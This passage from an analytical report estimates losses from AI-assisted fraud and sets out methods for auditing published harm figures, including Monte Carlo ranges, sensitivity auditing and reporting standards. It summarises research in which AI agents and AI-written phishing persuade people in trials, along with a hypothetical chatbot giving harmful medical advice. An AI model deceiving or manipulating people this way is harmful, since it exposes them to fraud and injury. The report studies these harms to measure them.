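|---|---|---|---|
| R, reported losses | $20.9 billion | $20.9 billion | 1 |
| m, under-reporting multiplier | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| s, share involving AI | 4.3 per cent | 30 per cent | 7 |
| c, fraction caused by AI | 10 per cent | 60 per cent | 6 |
| **H, loss due to AI** | **$0.3 billion** | **$45 billion** | **167** |

R is the FBI's total for internet crime, and 4.3 per cent of that total came from complaints that mentioned AI. The other values are illustrative. With these inputs, s contributes most to the spread, closely followed by c.

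### Why the extremes exaggerate

The range from $0.3 billion to $45 billion is too wide, because each end requires all three uncertain inputs to be extreme in the same direction. If the inputs are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of being below its low value, the chance that all three are that low is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

A Monte Carlo simulation allows for this. After perhaps 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs, the estimator sorts the results and reads off the 500th and the 9,500th, which enclose 90 per cent of them. If each input is as likely to be double its middle value as half of it, and the low and high values in the table each have a 5 per cent chance of being passed, this range is about $0.8 billion to $15.5 billion. The middle result is $3.5 billion. (With bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the same answer can be worked out by hand.)

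The inputs may also be related, which changes the range without changing the middle.

| Relationship between the inputs | 90 per cent range for H |
|---|---|
| s tends to be high when c is low (correlation −0.7) | $1.3–9.5 billion |
| Unrelated | $0.8–15.5 billion |
| s tends to be high when c is high (correlation 0.7) | $0.5–22 billion |
| m, s and c all rise and fall together | $0.3–45 billion |

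The correlation between s and c could be negative or positive. A broad definition of "using AI" raises s but lowers c, because it includes many scams where AI hardly mattered. However, if AI is more useful to criminals than people think, more of them will have adopted it, and both s and c will be high. An estimator can remove the effect of the definition by choosing one and setting c to match it. Here, s covers any use of generative AI, however minor.

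### Sourced values for R, m and s

The $20.9 billion includes crimes other than fraud, so the FBI's figure of $17.7 billion for "cyber-enabled fraud" fits the question better. Some of those victims live abroad. The state-by-state losses in the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) add up to 10 per cent less than the FBI's total for all crimes, although some of that gap may come from Americans who gave no state. The FBI also warns that its $1.4 billion for recovery scams, in which criminals charge victims for help in getting stolen money back, may include the victims' original losses. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

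The FTC's two estimates for 2024 imply values of 2.4 and 15 for the multiplier m. The Consumer Federation of America uses 7.1, because about 14 per cent of fraud victims in a 2017 government survey had reported to law enforcement. But 14 per cent is a share of victims, not of money, which probably makes 7.1 too high. Many of the victims who reported would also have gone to the local police and not the FBI, which makes it too low. A multiplier of 7.1 gives total losses of $148 billion, whereas Gallup's survey found $68 billion.

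The FBI's AI label covers only 2 per cent of romance-scam losses reported in complaints, but there is better evidence on s. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds, mostly trafficking survivors. The compounds specialise in romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends someone online, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. From late 2024, the team asked 34 insiders about AI, and all 34 said ChatGPT was part of daily operations. Workers used it to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history. The 34 are not a random sample, but their answers are hard to reconcile with a true share near 2 per cent.

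Email fraud seems to involve less AI. A study described by Columbia Engineering ran AI-text detectors on malicious emails and estimated that AI wrote at least 51 per cent of spam in April 2025, but about 14 per cent of business email compromise. Its lead author said attackers mainly used AI to reduce errors, not to change their strategy. These figures are shares of all the malicious emails studied, and AI's share of the emails that succeed may be different.

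Criminals' conversations are a weaker guide. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of a dark-web forum, found that mentions of AI rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterwards. That is a twentyfold increase, but only to about one mention a day, and a mention doesn't show that anyone used AI to steal.

### Does AI make scams work better?

The hardest input is c. If researchers can measure how often a scam succeeds with and without AI, and nothing else changes, then

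**c = 1 − (success rate without AI ÷ success rate with AI)**

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a trial in which 101 people received phishing emails. The link was clicked by 12 per cent of those who got a generic email and by 54 per cent of those who got one written for them, whether by a human expert or by AI. This makes c equal to 1 − 12/54, or 78 per cent, for a criminal who would otherwise have sent generic spam, and zero for one who would otherwise have written each email as well as the experts did. The trial measured clicks, and most people who click on a link don't lose money.

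In a longer test by Gressel and colleagues, 22 volunteers exchanged messages for seven days with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent, which makes c about 60 per cent.

Those percentages represent ten and four people, respectively. If the AI and human results are treated as coming from separate groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval for c runs from slightly below zero to about 85 per cent. Because each volunteer met both partners, the design may justify a narrower interval. The two partners also recommended different apps. A bigger problem for this estimate is that the human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have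 months of practice, so the trial probably overstates AI's advantage over them. The trial also tested an AI that replaced the worker entirely, whereas the insiders described workers who used AI as an aid, and none reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

Other experiments help to explain why AI messages work but don't yield a value for c:

- *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written phishing messages with four levels of personalisation. Participants chose to open the link in 36.9 per cent of cases, and each extra level raised the odds of that choice by 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 46). There were no human-written messages to compare.
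- *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used details from people's social media posts. Readers were less suspicious of the more personalised emails. A patient criminal could collect the same details by hand.
- *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) had human and AI voices read identical scam scripts. That is a well-matched comparison, but listeners only had to say which voices were artificial.
- *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) compared text messages that GPT-4 and human writers had each tailored to the recipient, but with only 25 recipients.

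Data on real scams have the opposite weakness. They record money, but the criminals chose for themselves whether to use AI. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee that cryptocurrency scams with payments to AI vendors took $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for other scams. Her employer, Chainalysis, sells tools for tracing such payments. If AI caused the whole difference, c would be 78 per cent. But large, well-organised gangs buy more of everything, including AI, so their size could explain some of the difference. Scams that used phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as ordinary ones, and the same reasoning would attribute more than 99 per cent of their takings to the kits. Many of the other scams probably used AI too, and paid for it in ways Chainalysis can't see.

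Comparing fraud levels over time doesn't cleanly separate AI's effect from other causes either. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) found that weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams to the website Chainabuse rose by about 722 when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, on top of a gradual rise. But criminals could hardly have reorganised their work around a new tool within days, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that month, which may have prompted more people to report. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scam messages that ask for a reply, but notes that cheap phishing kits were spreading in the same period.

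Success rates are also only part of c, because AI can let a gang contact more people. If AI raises a gang's total takings by a fraction g, then c = g ÷ (1 + g), so a gain of 50 per cent makes c 33 per cent. Staffing can limit such gains. In the compound division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87 per cent of staff found victims and won their trust, then handed them to senior staff who took the money. Tripling the number of conversations wouldn't triple the thefts unless the senior staff could handle the extra victims.

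### An estimate by type of fraud

Using one set of inputs for all fraud would give the wrong total even if every average were right. Suppose two types of fraud cost $10 billion each. In the first, s is 90 per cent and c is 30 per cent, so AI causes $2.7 billion of losses. In the second, s is 10 per cent and c is 2 per cent, so AI causes $0.02 billion, bringing the total to $2.72 billion. Multiplying the combined $20 billion by the average s of 50 per cent and the average c of 16 per cent gives $1.6 billion, about 40 per cent too low.

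| Type of fraud | R | m | s | c | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | 4 | 80% | 15% | $4.15 billion |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | 2 | 20% | 10% | $0.12 billion |
| Tech support and government impersonation | $2.93 billion | 4 | 20% | 10% | $0.23 billion |
| Romance | $0.93 billion | 5 | 60% | 15% | $0.42 billion |
| Other fraud | $2.14 billion | 8 | 20% | 10% | $0.34 billion |
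| **Total** | **$17.70 billion** | | | | **$5.3 billion** |

Only R comes straight from data. The values of m are judgements, chosen so that losses outside business email compromise add up to Gallup's $68 billion. I set m higher for romance scams, because victims are often ashamed, and for the mostly smaller losses in the last row. I set it lower for companies, which have good reason to call the FBI quickly while a bank might still freeze the transfer. The interviews with insiders support a high s for investment and romance scams, and the email study supports a low s for business email compromise. The 20 per cent in the other two rows is mostly a guess.

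Every value of c is a judgement. A c of 15 per cent means that AI increased takings by about 18 per cent. This is far below the trial results because most criminals in 2025 used AI to do familiar work somewhat better, and the alternative to AI was an experienced human scammer. A reader who thinks the trials are a better guide can put 60 per cent in the investment row, which raises that row to $16.6 billion.

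To estimate a range for H, suppose that m could be half or double these values, which makes total losses $37 billion to $148 billion, and that c could be a third or three times as large. Suppose also that errors in m and c affect all types of fraud together. With modest uncertainty in s, the 90 per cent range for H is roughly $1.4 billion to $20 billion. Uncertainty about c now accounts for about 70 per cent of the spread (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale). Uncertainty about s accounts for very little, because the interviews largely determined s for the biggest category.

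The central estimate attributes 7 per cent of fraud losses to AI. This can be roughly checked against losses reported to the FBI for all internet crime, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025. If AI had caused the entire rise, its share of 2025 losses would be 51 per cent. A 7 per cent share would equal about a seventh of the rise, which is at least plausible.

The Consumer Federation of America reached a similar figure, $6.3 billion, by multiplying the FBI's $893 million of AI-related losses by 7.1. The two estimates agree mostly by luck, because the Federation's calculation omits c and depends on victims having noticed the AI.

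### From victims' losses to social cost

The $5.3 billion measures victims' losses, not social cost. Most of the money probably went abroad, so the United States lost nearly that much. A world total would instead count the labour and equipment that criminals used up. Some of that labour comes from people trafficked into scam compounds. If AI replaced them, it would reduce one of the worst harms of this trade without changing the fraud victims' losses.

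The costs of lost time and distress depend on the number of extra victims, which can't be worked out from the $5.3 billion alone. At Gallup's average loss of about $4,500, there would be 1.2 million victims, and at $118,500, the average in the FBI's investment complaints, there would be about 44,000. If each spent 30 hours on the aftermath, valued at $20 an hour, lost time adds between $27 million and $700 million. If each suffered distress valued at $4,500, the illustrative amount used earlier for the retired teacher, that adds $0.2 billion to $5.3 billion. The cost to the country is then between $5.5 billion and $11 billion, even with the money losses held at their central value.

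Spending on defence needs its own line and data. The multiplier m doesn't apply to it, because a bank knows what it spends. The estimator would have to ask banks and other companies how much of that spending they would drop if criminals had no generative AI. Until someone does, the entry should read "not estimated".

AI also prevents fraud. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* encourages people to paste suspicious messages into ChatGPT and ask whether they look like scams, but the available evidence doesn't show how much money this saves. An estimate would multiply the number of real scams people checked by the share who would otherwise have paid and by the average loss. With invented inputs of one million scams, 5 per cent and $4,500, the saving is $225 million. An estimate should list this saving separately from the gross losses rather than subtract it, because the people AI protected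 are mostly not the people it harmed, and a government may be able to reduce the harm without giving up the protection. Fraud filters that banks had before generative AI don't count as a benefit of it. Money lost because a chatbot wrongly called a scam safe counts towards the gross losses.

### Data that would narrow the range

Knowing c exactly would narrow the estimate from $1.4–20 billion to about $2.6–11 billion, while knowing m exactly would narrow it only to about $1.7–16 billion. The most useful new evidence would therefore come from matched cases, in which experienced people run the same simulated scam with and without AI. With 500 volunteers in each group and the success rates Gressel and colleagues found, the 95 per cent confidence interval for c would be about 52 to 68 per cent. Such a trial should test AI as an aid to people as well as a replacement for them, because c for 2025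 depends mostly on AI's use as an aid.

Gangs' own records would be better still, because they cover real thefts. Police who seize a compound's computers could compare takings per worker before and after the gang adopted AI. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to AI models, which suggests that full automation added little to losses in 2025. That could change quickly as prices fall and models improve, so the same c shouldn't be used for later years.

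Bank records would help estimate m, because a bank can see payments to accounts it later links to fraud, whether or not the customer complained.

Researchers could also compare places or groups that gained access to a tool at different times. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* applied this approach to an Apple policy that restricted apps' tracking of users, and found that the policy significantly reduced fraud complaints. For AI, a researcher might compare losses among speakers of languages in which chatbots began writing fluently at different times. National chatbot bans would be a poor test because 30 of the 34 insiders said workers reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

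### When the harm has no market price

The same steps work for injuries from a chatbot's medical advice, but the calculation starts with use of the chatbot because few victims report such injuries. Suppose 10 million people ask about a symptom in a year. The chatbot wrongly tells 1 per cent of them to wait, and a fifth of those, or 20,000 people, follow the advice. Half of them would have waited anyway, which leaves 10,000 delays due to the chatbot. If 2 per cent of the delays cause an injury that takes away half a year of full health, the harm is 200 injuries and 100 lost years of full health. At $90,000 a year, that is $9 million. All these inputs are invented, but most can be measured. Doctors can grade a sample of answers, and a trial can compare what people do after asking a chatbot with what they do after an ordinary web search. The estimator should publish the 200 injuries first and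 the dollar value second, alongside the number of people whom the chatbot sent to a doctor in time.

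## Auditing a published figure

Most people who come across a harm estimate have a headline number and perhaps an hour to check it. That is enough time to catch many of the faults described so far if they do the quickest checks first.

| Step | Reject the figure if | Widen the range if |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first document | The trail runs in a circle or ends without a method | The method is public but some data are not |
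| Restate the claim with its unit, year and baseline | It measures something other than a loss | The year is old or the baseline is debatable |
| Rebuild the arithmetic | The inputs give a very different total, or a vital one is missing | The gap comes from rounding or a slip you can correct |
| Compare it with a ceiling | It is above the ceiling | It takes up a surprisingly large part of the ceiling |
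| Change the two most uncertain inputs | Plausible values reverse the decision it is meant to support | The total moves but the decision stays the same |
| Look for an independent estimate | Better data give a very different answer for the same quantity | The two differ by a factor of two or three |

Rejecting a figure means no longer using it as evidence. The harm may still be large.

In an invented example, a newspaper in a country with 500,000 lawyers runs the headline "AI mistakes cost law firms $9 billion a year." The newspaper cites a trade magazine, which cites a press release from a company that sells software for checking legal documents. The company surveyed 400 lawyers. Its commercial interest is a reason for care, but its survey can be examined, whereas the $67.4 billion figure for AI hallucinations can be traced only to a website. Sometimes the original source is slight. Warner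 (2021) traced Cybersecurity Ventures' $6 trillion figure for cybercrime and found that it seemed to depend on a single Microsoft blog post from January 2016.

According to the press release, lawyers spend an hour a week correcting AI's drafts, and the company priced that hour at the $400 they charge clients. The $9 billion is therefore the value, at billing rates, of the time lawyers would save if AI drafts needed no correction. This is a much weaker claim than the headline because it leaves out the time AI saves. A lawyer who saves three hours with AI and spends one correcting it is still two hours ahead.

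The arithmetic is correct, since 500,000 lawyers × 1 hour a week × 45 weeks × $400 an hour = $9 billion. If the country's law firms earn $200 billion a year, the figure is 4.5 per cent of their revenue, so it also passes the ceiling test. National income is a looser ceiling, and it limits only lost output, since the value of lost lives or wealth can exceed a year's income. Insured losses are a floor, because the total can't be less than what insurers paid, but comparing them with an estimate can still reveal that it is inflated. If insurers paid $100 million for a type of attack, a total of $50 billion implies that they covered only 0.2 per cent of the losses.

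A ceiling test, which compares an estimate with the total it is part of, takes minutes and can overturn an elaborate model. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum*, retell the case of a model that put South Africa's AIDS deaths in 1999 at 250,000, when deaths there from all causes totalled 375,000. A later model gave 92,000. The check discredited the first estimate but did not show that AIDS was a minor problem. The epidemic was real and went on to kill far more people each year.

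The two weakest inputs in the law-firm estimate are the time a lawyer spends on corrections and the price of an hour. If the typical lawyer spends 15 minutes a week on corrections, and an hour costs the firm $100 in salary, the total falls from $9 billion to $0.56 billion. Changing either input alone gives $2.25 billion, so testing them one at a time would miss the low end of the range. A rule that halved the correcting time would save between $0.28 billion and $4.5 billion. That is enough to justify a rule costing $200 million, but it might not cover one costing $1 billion.

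For the last step, a reader could look for law firms' own time records, since another survey by the same company would probably repeat the first one's faults. For cyber losses, the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA, 2023) has collected published estimates side by side, both per incident and in aggregate.

### What a 28-fold range can tell a reader

RAND's 2018 model of global cyber risk starts with the value that each industry in each country has exposed to cyber incidents, and counts a fraction of it as the direct cost. It then estimates the knock-on losses from records of what industries buy from one another, which cover more than 60 countries. *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator* (Dreyer, 2018) is a version of the model in which users can change the inputs.

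In *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2018), who advised the project, quotes its estimates of direct costs at $275 billion to $6.6 trillion and total costs at $799 billion to $22.5 trillion, or 1.1 to 32.4 per cent of gross domestic product. Dividing the totals by these percentages gives an economy of about $70 trillion, well below today's world output.

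Nearly all of the uncertainty in the total comes from the direct costs, which vary 24-fold. The total is 2.9 times the direct cost at the low end of the range and 3.4 times at the high end, so the knock-on calculation adds little to the spread, even though it needs by far the most data. Better estimates of how much value is exposed and what fraction of it attackers could destroy would therefore do the most to narrow the range.

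RAND's range is too wide to rank cybercrime against other problems or to set a budget. The true cost could also be below RAND's minimum of $799 billion. The central estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues is about $500 billion a year, and both figures could be sound because RAND's lower results assume that every attack succeeds. A range covers only the inputs that the modellers varied, and readers can mistake it for the answer to another question. Still, readers can adjust the inputs to RAND's range, which makes it more useful than a precise total with hidden inputs.

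### Looking behind the inputs

**Sensitivity auditing** extends sensitivity analysis to the choices that people make before they calculate anything. Its current checklist, in Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, has seven rules, which amount to the following:

1. Check whether the mathematics is there to impress people.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including ones the modellers have forgotten.
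3. Look for uncertainty that someone has played down or exaggerated.
4. Find the assumptions that matter before your critics do.
5. Let other people see how the model works.
6. Ask whether the calculation answers the right question, and whose losses it ignores.
7. Vary all the uncertain inputs together.

A Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, on top of about 110, shows why the second rule matters. The government had asked its public health institute to calculate how many cases there would be if power lines cause the disease. Researchers later identified 35 assumptions behind the estimate. In a workshop with the institute's experts, they ranked the assumptions by influence and found that the most influential had the weakest support. The most troublesome were buried in risk figures that the institute had borrowed from other studies,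 so checking the institute's arithmetic would not have revealed them.

Ordinary sensitivity analysis also fails when the true value is outside the range tested. The safety model for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada contained 286 smaller models and assumed that water seeps through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. According to the account that Saltelli and colleagues cite, scientists then found traces from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, which implied a rate of about three metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range.

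**NUSAP** is an older system for grading the quality of each number. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread (the margin of error), assessment (an overall verdict on reliability) and pedigree (how people produced the number). Experts score pedigree on several criteria, here from 0 to 4. The illustrative scores below are for two inputs to the estimate of AI-assisted fraud: the losses reported to the FBI and the fraction of AI-related losses that AI caused.

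| Criterion | Reported losses | Fraction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| How closely the evidence matches the quantity | 3: victims state what they lost | 1: volunteers install a harmless app |
| Amount of data | 3: about a million complaints | 1: a few small trials |
| Rigour of the method | 3 | 2 |
| Checks against other measurements | 1 | 0 |
| **Total out of 16** | **10** | **4** |

The scores are most useful alongside a sensitivity analysis. An input with a low score and a large effect on the total deserves the most attention, and the fraction of harm caused by AI has both. Adding up the scores is convenient but imprecise, since four weak criteria aren't necessarily twice as bad as two.

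The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency has adopted NUSAP in its guidance, and the European Commission recommends sensitivity auditing. There is less evidence that either method improves decisions. Researchers who helped develop the methods wrote many of the published applications, which mostly examine finished work. Lo Piano and colleagues, for example, criticise a forecast that the world could farm 438 million fewer hectares by 2050, when estimates of the land farmed today are uncertain by about 1,000 million hectares.

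One audit clearly changed opinions. Researchers listed 30 steps and assumptions in an estimate of the cost of a large nuclear accident, and the people consulted largely rejected the model as a tool for policy. Rejecting it was progress only if they had something better to use.

Audits can also be misused to create doubt or delay. Saltelli and colleagues describe how tobacco companies exaggerated the uncertainty about smoking, and how critics of a 2006 US proposal for stricter risk assessments saw it as a way to slow regulators down. An auditor can guard against this by testing low estimates as hard as high ones.

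### Reporting rules for health estimates

Health agencies publish many figures for countries that have little or no data. Stevens, Hogan and Boerma found in *Improving reporting of health estimates* (2016) that for more than half of 35 indicators, fewer than 75 per cent of countries had data. Agencies often fill the gaps with models. A group convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) therefore published GATHER, a list of 18 items to report with every global health estimate. They include the funders, the inputs likely to be biased, how to access the computer code and the reasons for any change from earlier estimates.

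A change in how data are collected can look like a change in the thing being measured. In 1998, vaccination appeared to WHO staff to have fallen worldwide because India, Indonesia and Bangladesh had switched from official records to household surveys, which gave lower rates. Actual vaccination had not fallen. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's headline figure of a 57 per cent drop in scam losses needed a similar explanation beside it.

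Danovaro-Holliday, Gacic-Dobo and colleagues later checked the vaccination estimates against GATHER in *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage (WUENIC)* (2021). They found full compliance on 17 items and partial compliance on one. Most of the team worked for the agencies that produce the estimates, and some of the ratings look generous. For the item on sensitivity analysis, for example, they cite reviews by outside experts. They also stress that compliance gives readers the information to judge an estimate but doesn't make the estimate good.

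The effect of the GATHER guidelines is hard to isolate. *Ancillary health effects of climate mitigation scenarios as drivers of policy uptake*, a review of studies on the health benefits of climate policies, found that most of the studies largely met the guidelines without mentioning them.

### Official manuals in 2026

The UK government's Green Book has several rules that would improve private estimates. Officials must give a central estimate and a range, and correct for optimism using the average error in their past forecasts. They should prefer values inferred from people's behavior over values taken from surveys. They must not count the extra spending that almost any public project causes in the wider economy.

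A 2025 review found that, even with the manual, officials relied too much on one number, the ratio of benefits to costs, and that government business cases were not transparent enough. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) reports that the new edition forbids rejecting a project just because its ratio is below a threshold, and that departments now publish the business cases for major projects.

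An independent review has recommended cutting the main discount rate from 3.5 to 3.0 per cent, and the Treasury has yet to decide. The change would raise the present value of a £1,000 loss in 30 years from £356 to £412. For losses to health, officials already use 1.5 per cent, which gives a present value of £640.

Circular A-4, the White House's manual for analysing regulations, has recommended discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent since 2003, except while a 2023 revision was in force. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the revision replaced those rates with 2 per cent, and lower rates for effects in the distant future. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until the White House withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. At 7 per cent, a loss 50 years away counts for less than a tenth of what it does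 at 2 per cent, so an auditor has to check which version was in force when an agency made its estimate. The auditor may also need to check whether the estimate was for regulation or federal spending, since Robinson noted after the withdrawal that a similar 2023 revision of the spending manual was still in place.

Security companies and consultancies don't have to follow either manual, but a government could still refuse to cite outside figures that don't meet its own standards.

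### Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) is a non-profit that estimates the cost of individual cyber attacks on the UK soon after they happen. Its technical committee, led by Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, assigns each major attack a category from 1 to 5, with 5 the most severe. The insurance industry backed the CMC's creation. Alarming figures could help insurers sell policies, but insurers also need a neutral measure of disasters that might trigger large claims.

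According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, analysts use six measures of cost, including lost business, rebuilding computer systems and disruption to suppliers. They then estimate how many people the attack affected. The attack's category depends on both results.

The CMC treated the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in spring 2025 as one event, costing £270–440 million, and placed it in category 2. It placed that summer's attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in category 3. Wells (2025) reports a central estimate of £1.9 billion, a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and a warning that the loss could be higher if the attack had damaged factory control systems. Category 3 covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), so the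 estimate could be wrong by a large amount without changing the category.

Hallam's *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (2025) reports that JLR's UK factories usually make about 1,000 cars a day. A five-week shutdown with five working days a week would mean 25,000 fewer cars, so the £1.9 billion estimate works out at £76,000 per car. That is roughly the price of a new Land Rover, and the companies also saved money on parts they didn't need, so the shutdown alone can't explain the total. The rest has to come from repairs and a slow restart. According to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025), the CMC didn't expect a full recovery until January 2026, so the estimate, published in October 2025, was partly a forecast.

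JLR declined to comment on the estimate, but its accounts allow a partial check. The CMC expected the company to bear more than half of the loss, or at least £950 million. In the quarter to September 2025, JLR lost £485 million before tax and exceptional items, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier, and recorded another £196 million of costs from the attack. The fall in profit and the attack costs add up to £1.08 billion. This is encouragingly close to the CMC's figure, but the comparison is rough because American tariffs caused some of the fall and the total excludes the losses after September.

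The range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion looks too narrow as a measure of what Britain lost. Part of the loss was only a delay if JLR later built some of the missing cars, and part was a transfer within Britain if buyers chose another British-made car.

Press reports also changed the claim. TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history* assigned the whole £1.9 billion to the company and appeared to include £1.5 billion "from government loans". The government had guaranteed a loan of that size, and the guarantee would lead to a loss only if JLR failed to repay the loan.

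### What an estimate of AI harm should publish

AI harm estimates have no equivalent of GATHER. A short standard could require the following:

| Disclosure | Example for AI-assisted fraud |
|---|---|
| The claim in one sentence, with unit, year, place and baseline | Money lost by US victims in 2025, compared with criminals having no generative AI |
| A spreadsheet or code that reproduces the total | Losses, multipliers and shares for each type of fraud |
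| Every input marked as measured or judged, and who judged it | Reported losses are measured; the fraction caused by AI is judged |
| Who paid, what they sell and whether they saw the results early | A bank, a security company or an AI developer |
| Gross harm, harm prevented and the net result, on separate lines | Thefts due to AI, and thefts that AI helped people avoid |
| A range that varies all the uncertain inputs together | With the share of the spread that each input causes |
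| A date and data source for checking any forecast | The FBI's report on 2027 losses, due in 2028 |

Labeling inputs as measured or judged would probably help most for the least effort. Publishers might object that the labels make honest work look weak beside a total that a competitor presents with confidence. That is a real drawback, and the best remedy is for governments and newspapers to stop quoting totals whose inputs aren't labeled.

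The check date would let forecasters build a track record. If a firm's earlier forecasts averaged 1.5 times the actual figures, readers could divide its next one by 1.5, which is how the Green Book corrects for optimism. The firm should name the data source in advance so that nobody can choose a more flattering one later.

### Who could check it

Public auditors such as the US Government Accountability Office, which could not find the sources of the counterfeiting figures, have legal powers and no commercial interest in the result. But they are slow and usually work on what legislators ask for. Academics cost less, although Saltelli and colleagues admit that researchers get little reward for reproducing someone else's model. A body like the CMC could respond within weeks. For AI, it would need funding from several sides, because people would be suspicious of a centre funded only by AI developers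 or only by security companies.

The best evidence is often confidential. Banks know which payments were fraudulent, and AI companies can see some of the requests that criminals make. Publishing these records could expose victims or teach criminals how to avoid detection. But if they stay secret, readers have to trust a company that may benefit from the figure. An auditor could rerun the calculation on the company's computers and report whether the total is correct, but the company could still choose which records to provide, and lawyers might take months to agree on terms.

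Estimators who rely on private data can make their work easier to check by publishing a second total that uses only public data. Suppose fraud costs $10 billion and a bank's private records put AI's share at 25 per cent, while public evidence puts it between 5 and 50 per cent. The estimator would report $2.5 billion from the private records and $0.5 billion to $5 billion from the public evidence. A reader who distrusts the bank can use the public range, and a government can check whether the private figure would change its decision before paying to audit the bank's records.
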